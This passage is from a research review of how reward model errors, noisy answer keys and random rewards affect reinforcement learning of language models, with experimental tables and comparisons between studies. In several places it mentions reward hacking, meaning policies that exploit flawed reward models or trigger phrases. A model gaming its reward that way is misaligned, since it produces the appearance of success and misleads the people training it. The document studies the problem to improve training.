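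Suppose a policy writes three answers, A, B and C, equally often, and C is the best and A the worst. One reward model gives A 0.50, B 0.51 and C 0.52, which ranks all three correctly. Another gives A 0.20, B 0 and C 1, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong by ranking A above B. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, C has an advantage of 0.01 under the first model and 0.60 under the second, so the less accurate model pushes the policy towards the best answer 60 times as hard.

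Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over prompts. Making V a thousand times smaller therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's own score. For any starting policy, they also construct a perfectly accurate reward model that teaches arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that teaches quickly. The fast one scores a single good answer far above everything else and ranks nearly all the other pairs wrongly.

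In the three-answer example, GRPO would remove most of the difference because it divides by the standard deviation. C's advantage would be 1.22 under the first model and 1.39 under the second. The proofs cover policy gradients without that division, and the main experiments used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation.

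In those experiments, the policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, supplied the true reward. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by keeping ArmoRM's ranking of answers but reducing the gaps between their rewards. All rewards were on the same overall scale.

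| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models. During the first couple of epochs, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from the learned models levelled off sooner, and reward hacking could reverse them.

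Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to one model, whose reward gaps the researchers altered to slow training. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so those runs can't show which one helped. The run on the true reward is better evidence because nobody altered its reward gaps.

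The table also shows that a reward model's accuracy depends on which answers it is tested on. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback had the highest accuracy of the five on UltraFeedback answers and the lowest on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that such models trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

The best reward model also varied with the starting policy, so a single leaderboard cannot rank reward models for every policy. In a test of four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score gave rewards with the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own reward, but the true reward did not rise accordingly because the model's accuracy was low. Accuracy matters more in best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because the method uses only the order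 of the scores.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises. Their main proof uses a simple policy in which each answer has its own parameter. Training changes that parameter at the rate

π(y) · A(y)

where π(y) is the answer's probability and A(y) its advantage. A common answer with a fairly good reward can therefore gain ground faster than a rare answer with the best reward.

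Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and 79 bad answers have −1 each. The table compares training on these rewards with training on rewards that wrongly give the mediocre answer −1. "Push" is the rate of change above.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Push | Altered reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.016 | 1 | +0.020 |
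| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | +0.284 | −1 | −0.004 |
| Each bad answer | 1% | −1 | −0.004 | −1 | −0.0002 |

With the true reward, the push on the mediocre answer is about 18 times the push on the best one. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the best answer becomes less likely at first. With the altered reward, only the best answer gets a positive push.

Shang and colleagues prove that training on the true reward can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough. The policy first learns to give a mediocre answer almost every time. The gradient is then close to zero, so the policy takes a very long time to move away from that answer.

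Their categories follow from the same reasoning:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A low reward for a mediocre answer that is more common than the best one | Helpful, because the policy doesn't stall on it |
| A wrong reward below the policy's starting average | Harmless, unless the answer is one of the best |
| A wrong reward for an answer the policy almost never writes | Harmless |
| A middling reward for a common bad answer | Harmful, because the policy can stall on it |
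| A higher reward for a bad answer than for the best one | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking |

An error can change category when the policy changes. An error on a rare answer is guaranteed to be harmless only for a limited time, because the guarantee requires the answer's starting probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. This fits what happened with trigger phrases, which often died out when they were rare but could take over when they were common.

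Errors in the helpful category also may not help in practice. The proof uses exact gradients, so even a very rare best answer contributes to every update. In real training, the policy must sample that answer before it can learn from it. If it never does, removing the reward for mediocre answers removes the only useful signal. Mediocre answers can also be a step towards better ones, and Shang and colleagues show that the delay need not occur when the mediocre and better answers have similar features.

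They tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When both instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. Exceptions included cases where the policy learned both instructions quickly with partial credit but the stricter reward failed.

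Shang and colleagues also adjusted ranking accuracy so that a misranked pair doesn't count as an error if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. For example, if the better answer scores 0.2, the worse one 0.3 and the average answer 0.5, training will probably discourage both. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is still a poor way to choose a reward model.

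### Wrong reference answers

A verifier can compare answers perfectly and still give wrong rewards if its answer key is wrong. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because of a 2025 study in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers that were supposedly all wrong. The model's final accuracy on MATH-500 was within 5 points of what it reached when trained on correct answers.

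Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked that dataset in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The supposedly wrong answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, but eight in a sample of 20 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checker did not match equivalent answers written in different forms. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem and GPT-5 to compare them with the supposedly wrong ones. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems. A final manual check of 100 examples found no mistakes, so the remaining error rate is probably below 3%.

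Training on the cleaned set of wrong answers gave a MATH-500 accuracy 9.0 points lower than training on correct answers. That accuracy was about the same as from rewarding every response with a boxed answer, right or wrong.

The right answers hidden in the old dataset probably explain only part of the difference between this loss and the earlier 5 points. Zhu and Kang found average losses of 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers and 9.8 points with 100%. If the loss grew linearly between those values, having 16.4% right answers would reduce it by about 1.5 points, not 4. Training settings may also matter, since Zhu and Kang's learning rate was ten times that of a later random-reward experiment that followed Shao and colleagues' configuration.

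Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion for some models. They also used wrong answers that the model tends to give. For a chosen share of problems, they sampled 96 responses from the model and replaced the correct answer with the most common wrong one.

| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
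| Policy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Training problems | 12,769 in the all-wrong set | 2,048, each solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts |
| Tests | Five mathematics benchmarks | Mathematics, science and graph problems |
| Few wrong answers | Loss of 1.5 points at 10%, and a measurable loss at 20–30% | Close to clean training up to 30% in most settings |
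| Many wrong answers | Loss of 9.8 points at 100% | Qwen still improves at 70% on mathematics and science; Llama, and Qwen on graph problems, get worse from 50% |

The two sets of results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Assuming even growth again, Zhu and Kang's loss at 30% would be a little over 3 points. Rahman and colleagues plot their noise results as curves, where a difference that small could still look close to clean training. They also emphasise that Qwen keeps improving on its starting point, while Zhu and Kang emphasise the gap from training on correct answers, and both can be true of the same policy.

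The choice of problems may also have made Rahman and colleagues' runs more tolerant of label errors, because every model could already solve each of its training problems some of the time. What the policy learns from correctly labelled data can also help it find the right answers to mislabelled problems.

A single benchmark score can miss some of the harm from wrong labels. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the policy trained on wrong answers beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct answers, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers.

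Rahman and colleagues link the difference between models to what happens before reinforcement learning. When they trained on only eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B reached nearly its maximum reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and improved more on new problems. Llama's reasoning also supported its correct final answers less often, which suggests that it had memorised some of them. Llama's training reward hardly changed when the answer key contained more wrong answers, so it seems to have learned the faulty key almost as easily as the correct one.

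They then gave the Llama base model another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and trained it on worked reasoning. With 70% of answers wrong, this version improved the most during reinforcement learning. Worked reasoning without the extra text gave no meaningful improvement at that noise level. The experiment suggests that tolerance depends on prior training rather than something fixed about the Llama family, although it covers only one small model.

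Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of errors that people had made. They corrected the sample of 600 database-query tasks mentioned earlier, 62% of which had errors. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original tasks than after training on the corrected ones. This is stronger evidence about training in practice than the results with artificial mathematics labels, because the errors are real and the models are much larger. However, it comes from one dataset with an unusually high error rate.

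### Replacing wrong answers during training

A wrong label can mislead the policy only if some response matches it. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such labels active. A label is inactive if the policy never produces it, in which case every response fails and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

Their method, Online Label Refinement (OLR), looks for a better label among the policy's own answers. For each problem, it records the most common answer in every epoch and the share of responses that give it. After an initial period, it replaces the label if two conditions hold:

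- The share has been rising, with a fitted slope above a chosen threshold.
- The current most common answer is also the one that has most often held first place in earlier epochs.

In the earlier problem, the answer key lists 12, but the correct answer is 15. If 15 is the policy's most common answer for five epochs, with shares of 30%, 40%, 45%, 55% and 60%, the slope is 0.075 per epoch. This is above 0.05, the best threshold in Yang and colleagues' tests, so OLR would change the label to 15. But if 12 is already the policy's most common answer, rewards based on the faulty key may increase its share, and OLR would then keep the wrong label.

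Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. They used wrong answers the policy had just generated as active labels and strings it was unlikely to write as inactive labels. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model scored 24.8.

| Wrong labels | Inactive: GRPO | Inactive: with OLR | Active: GRPO | Active: with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
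| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

OLR helped at every noise level. The size of the gains is uncertain, since with active labels OLR scored 3.2 points higher at 50% noise than at 30%, which is probably chance. The comparison also has no run on entirely correct labels, so it doesn't show how much of the performance lost to label noise OLR recovered.

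In the run with 50% active noise, the most common answer was right for more than 90% of the problems that met both conditions. Ignoring the labels and rewarding agreement with the majority scored 36.9, slightly better than ordinary GRPO on the active labels, half of which were wrong. OLR, which used the labels, scored 41.9, so they were worth keeping. They seem to have improved the policy enough for its majority answers to help correct the rest.

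Labels that the policy rarely matches can still do harm. Zhu and Kang replaced every answer with a random whole number between 1 and 1,000, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Most groups of responses would have contained no match and had no effect. But with 16 responses to a problem, a single chance match gets an advantage of +3.87, the highest possible. When no label is correct, such matches may supply most of the updates, and they reward guesses. Yang and colleagues left at least 10% of the labels correct, which may be why their policy still improved with 90% inactive labels.

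### Gains from random rewards

The 2025 study by Shao and colleagues also found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 about three-quarters as much as correct rewards did. They attribute the gain to ratio clipping, which may amplify the model's existing tendencies. Clipping usually limits the increase in a token's probability to 20% per update, so a probability of 0.60 can rise to 0.72, but one of 0.010 can rise only to 0.012. They suggest that this favours the model's tendency to reason in code, which works well on these problems.

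Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this explanation by turning clipping off. The same model often improved under random rewards without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that, for their training settings, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is strong evidence that the gains don't require clipping.

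Under random rewards, the entropy, or spread, of the policy's answers fell with clipping and rose without it. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve in both cases, so lower entropy alone cannot explain the gains. Making a policy more certain raises accuracy if its most likely answer is usually right and lowers it if that answer is usually wrong.

One hypothesis is that the outcome depends on how strong the model is relative to the difficulty of the training problems. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping. That run collapsed around step 150, but the model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little when trained on harder competition problems.

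Their mathematical account of this pattern is less convincing. If n of G answers are right, they define the expected damage from random rewards as

n(G − n)/G

With random rewards, the average damage equals the total advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, that a perfect judge would give to the right answers. With 16 answers, the damage is 1.75 whether 14 are right or only 2, so the formula does not favour strong models. Another theorem shows that for strong models, less of the damage comes from groups with more false positives than false negatives. That may make the errors less harmful, but random rewards still do not favour right answers.

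The third explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data included the test problems. The evidence is that the model could complete more than half of them from memory, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. Gupta and Joshi add that the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark built to avoid this overlap.

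Chen and colleagues state that the distilled Llama model's base model and its teacher had both seen MATH-500 material. The distilled model's gains therefore cannot rule out contamination as the explanation, although Chen and colleagues argue that they do. The weaker Qwen model's failure shows that contamination is not enough by itself. Random rewards may help a model use knowledge it already has, whether a general skill or a memory of the test. A large rise on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a noisy judge provides a good training signal.

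### Which disagreements remain

Gupta and Joshi conclude that most contradictions in this research disappear when results are compared for the same kind of error. The finding that an imperfect verifier is good enough came from experiments with random flips, while the finding that noisy data is destructive came from experiments with the model's own wrong answers. The failure to learn at 50% flips and the large losses under a fixed budget and a KL penalty also fit the theory of random errors.

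The kind of error doesn't explain why Zhu and Kang's findings differ from those of Rahman and colleagues, since both used answers that the model tends to get wrong. A direct test would train the same models on the same problems and compare them at each noise level. It is also still unclear why random rewards produce gains.

Researchers also give conflicting advice on how to choose a verifier. Plesner and colleagues recommend putting precision first, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximising J. Neither metric is enough alone, because precision changes with the policy and J doesn't show the mix of errors. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and comparing the result with runs on random and format-only rewards.

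Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results came from a single run or from one policy paired with one judge. Llama models tolerated less noise than Qwen models in direct comparisons, so other models may not tolerate a noise level that Qwen does.
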